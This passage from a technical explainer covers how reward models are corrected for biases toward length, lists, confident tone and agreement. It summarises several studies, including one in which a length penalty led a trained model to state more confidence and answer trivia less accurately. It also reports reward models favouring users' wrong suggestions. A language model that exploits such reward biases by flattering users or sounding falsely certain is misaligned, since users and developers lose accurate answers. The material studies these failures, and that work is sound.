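With $\alpha=1$, this removes the activation's entire component along $p$. When the last layer is linear, with weights $u$, the score changes by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(u^\top p)$, which is a fixed multiple of that component. If adding a list shifts the component by the same amount in every context, the edit changes every margin for lists by the same amount.

In a controlled test with five reward models, the length edit brought accuracy on long-winded correct answers closer to accuracy on concise ones. This held for an older model that favoured length and for newer ones that penalised it. The edit also helped when the models were used to select from 64 candidates per prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and four of the five models picked better responses by a length-adjusted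 measure. On maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same editing method also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt in all five models. Before the edit, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

The right strength varies by model. In one test, the researchers appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then measured the correlation between the confidence level of the statement the reward model scored highest and whether the answer was right. For Skywork's Qwen-based model with eight billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha=1$ and disappeared at $\alpha=1.5$. For Skywork's Llama-based model, $\alpha=1$ lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

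Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce sycophancy without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing some other loss. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion far too often, but they also favoured correct suggestions, as they should, on 60% to 99.6% of the questions they could otherwise answer. The value of agreeing depends on whether the user is right, so any correction that treats all agreement alike will have this problem.

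### When zero is the wrong target

The repairs differ in what they hold fixed and in what they take for granted:

| Repair | What stays fixed in the comparison | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crome | The rest of the response, as far as the rewriter manages it | The list of attributes that matter is complete |
| DynaCF | Content, prompt and rejected response | Surface form should not decide a preference |
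| Independence penalty | Nothing, or only the label | Quality is similar across the attribute's values |
| Factored model | Nothing | What matters can be separated from what does not |
| Removing a direction | The question and the correctness of the answer | The effect is unwanted in every context |

Subtracting the same amount from every margin fixes an error that is the same in every context. If people's margins for lists are +2 in one context and −1 in another, and the reward model's are +4 and +1, subtracting 2 makes the reward model's margins match people's. The developer needs human judgments to know to subtract 2. Setting the average effect to zero would instead subtract 2.5 and leave margins of +1.5 and −1.5.

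The result is much worse for a reward model that ignores context. One trained on 99% instructions and 1% letters gives lists a margin of about 1.94 in both contexts, so reducing the margin to zero removes the preference for lists from instructions as well as letters. Suppose one candidate letter in ten has bullets, half of the candidate instructions are lists, and the candidates are otherwise equally good. In best-of-16 sampling, the repaired model picks a bulleted letter 10% of the time, much less often than before. But it also picks a list for only half of the instructions, although 88% of people want one. Its average loss on the training mix rises from 0.38 to 0.69, the same as predicting 50% for every comparison.

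Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of damage for length in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. One correction, Bal, balances the training pairs so that the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. Another, Odin, learns separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score.

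| Method | Failures where people chose the longer response | Failures where they chose the shorter one | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Bal | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| Odin | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive correction | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Both corrections more than doubled the failures in the first column. Bu and colleagues call the pairs in that column "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by which response people chose rather than by what the prompt asked for. Any method that reduces a preference for length will fail more often in the first column and less often in the second, even if the preference was a mistake. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence, because it means length helped predict people's choices. It cannot show whether people wanted the detail or chose the longer answer out of habit.

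### Letting the correction depend on the prompt

The adaptive correction in the last row is Bu and colleagues' own answer to the problem. It has a quality score $q$, which training keeps uncorrelated with length, and a length score $l$. A third output, $a$, reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+a(x)\,l(x,y)$$

This formula allows a preference for length to reverse if $a(x)$ can be negative. To check whether the model adapts, the researchers took pairs of responses from four online forums, about academia, cooking, baking and law, and lengthened one response in each pair while shortening the other. The adaptive model relied more on length in forums where human ratings tracked length more closely. Odin relied little on length in all four forums.

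As a reward model, the adaptive version beat both other corrections in all five of the paper's settings. It beat ordinary training in only two, losing on technical questions and with two other starting models. It did better when used to train a language model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting model won 37% and lost 28% against one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. The model trained with Odin won 28% and lost 31%.

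Another response is to choose a narrower target. *One Bias After Another* aims to stop length from making a wrong answer score higher than a right one, rather than to remove the effect of length entirely. A reward model can therefore still favour detail when someone requests it. This target works for questions with checkable answers, but not for tasks without them, such as writing condolence letters.

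For such prompts, the most direct repair is to add controlled pairs labeled by people who have seen the prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained on counterfactual pairs in which the response with the attribute always lost. If people judged the pairs instead, they would prefer lists in instructions but not in letters, and the training data would show this reversal directly. No published repair seems to have used human-judged pairs for several attributes at once.

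### When the pressure moves to another attribute

A repair can correct the attribute it targets and still do harm through others that nobody was monitoring. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this with a length penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a strong Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times.

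| | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have concluded that the training worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. The penalty probably discouraged expressions of doubt because they add words, and reward models already favour answers that sound confident.

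A simplified case from the paper shows why testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot reveal such a shift. Suppose a reward model gives $a$ points per unit of length and $w$ per unit of accuracy, and only the accuracy is worth anything. Among the starting language model's responses, length has correlation $\rho$ with hedging and $\kappa$ with accuracy. If each attribute is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, removing the length term changes the trained model's average hedging and true reward by

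$$\Delta_{\text{hedging}}=-\frac{\rho\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{true}}=-\frac{\kappa\,a\,w}{\beta}$$

With $a=0.5$, $w=1$, $\beta=1$, $\rho=0.4$ and $\kappa=0.3$, the repair lowers hedging by 0.2 and true reward by 0.15. If $\kappa$ is −0.3, the same repair raises true reward by 0.15. The correlations $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are properties of the language model being trained, so the same reward model, with the same score on every fixed test, can help one language model and harm another. The paper proves this even for tests with access to the true reward.

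Its re-tests of published repairs show a related problem. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. It reports an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models. In the re-test with five reward models on AlpacaEval, the correlation between score and length over all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models ended up penalising length, and for three of them the correlation was larger in absolute value than before. Best-of-N accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points for one model.

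This can happen because a correlation over all prompts, like a naive estimate, includes the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the overall trend can then penalise the longer of two responses to the same question. Other length corrections should be checked for the same problem. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, fits a curve relating length to reward, and *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, generates pairs designed to separate content from wordiness.

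Of the 30 repairs that *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys, five lowered true quality in at least one reported setting. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained or selected responses but did not track enough other attributes, and 13 did not measure the quality of such responses. But substitution is not inevitable. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy. It might have been expected to encourage sycophancy because, in a separate sample of 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors were at fault, responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

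### Tests to repeat after a repair

The developer should run each of these before and after the repair, on prompts and rewrites that the repair did not use.

- **Controlled pairs in each context.** The margins should move towards people's margins in every context. A smaller average effect is not enough.
- **The same two responses under two prompts.** If the interaction shrinks towards zero while people's is large, the repair has removed a conditional preference.
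- **Pairs where people chose the response with the attribute, and pairs where they chose the one without it.** Report the two failure rates separately, next to those of a rule that always favours or always avoids the attribute.
- **Correlations within prompts.** For length, score many responses to each prompt and compute the correlation prompt by prompt.
- **General accuracy, with a limit fixed in advance.** *One Bias After Another* accepted any loss that was reliably below five points on RewardBench 2, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The actual loss was at most 0.8 points, so a stricter limit would have been reasonable.
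- **The spread of the margins.** If the repair shrinks every margin and the developer leaves $\beta$ unchanged, weaker training can look like a successful repair.
- **Responses selected or trained with the repaired model.** Use best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting language models from different families. Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy whichever attribute was the target, and judge quality by correct answers or by people, since the repaired reward model cannot grade its own results.
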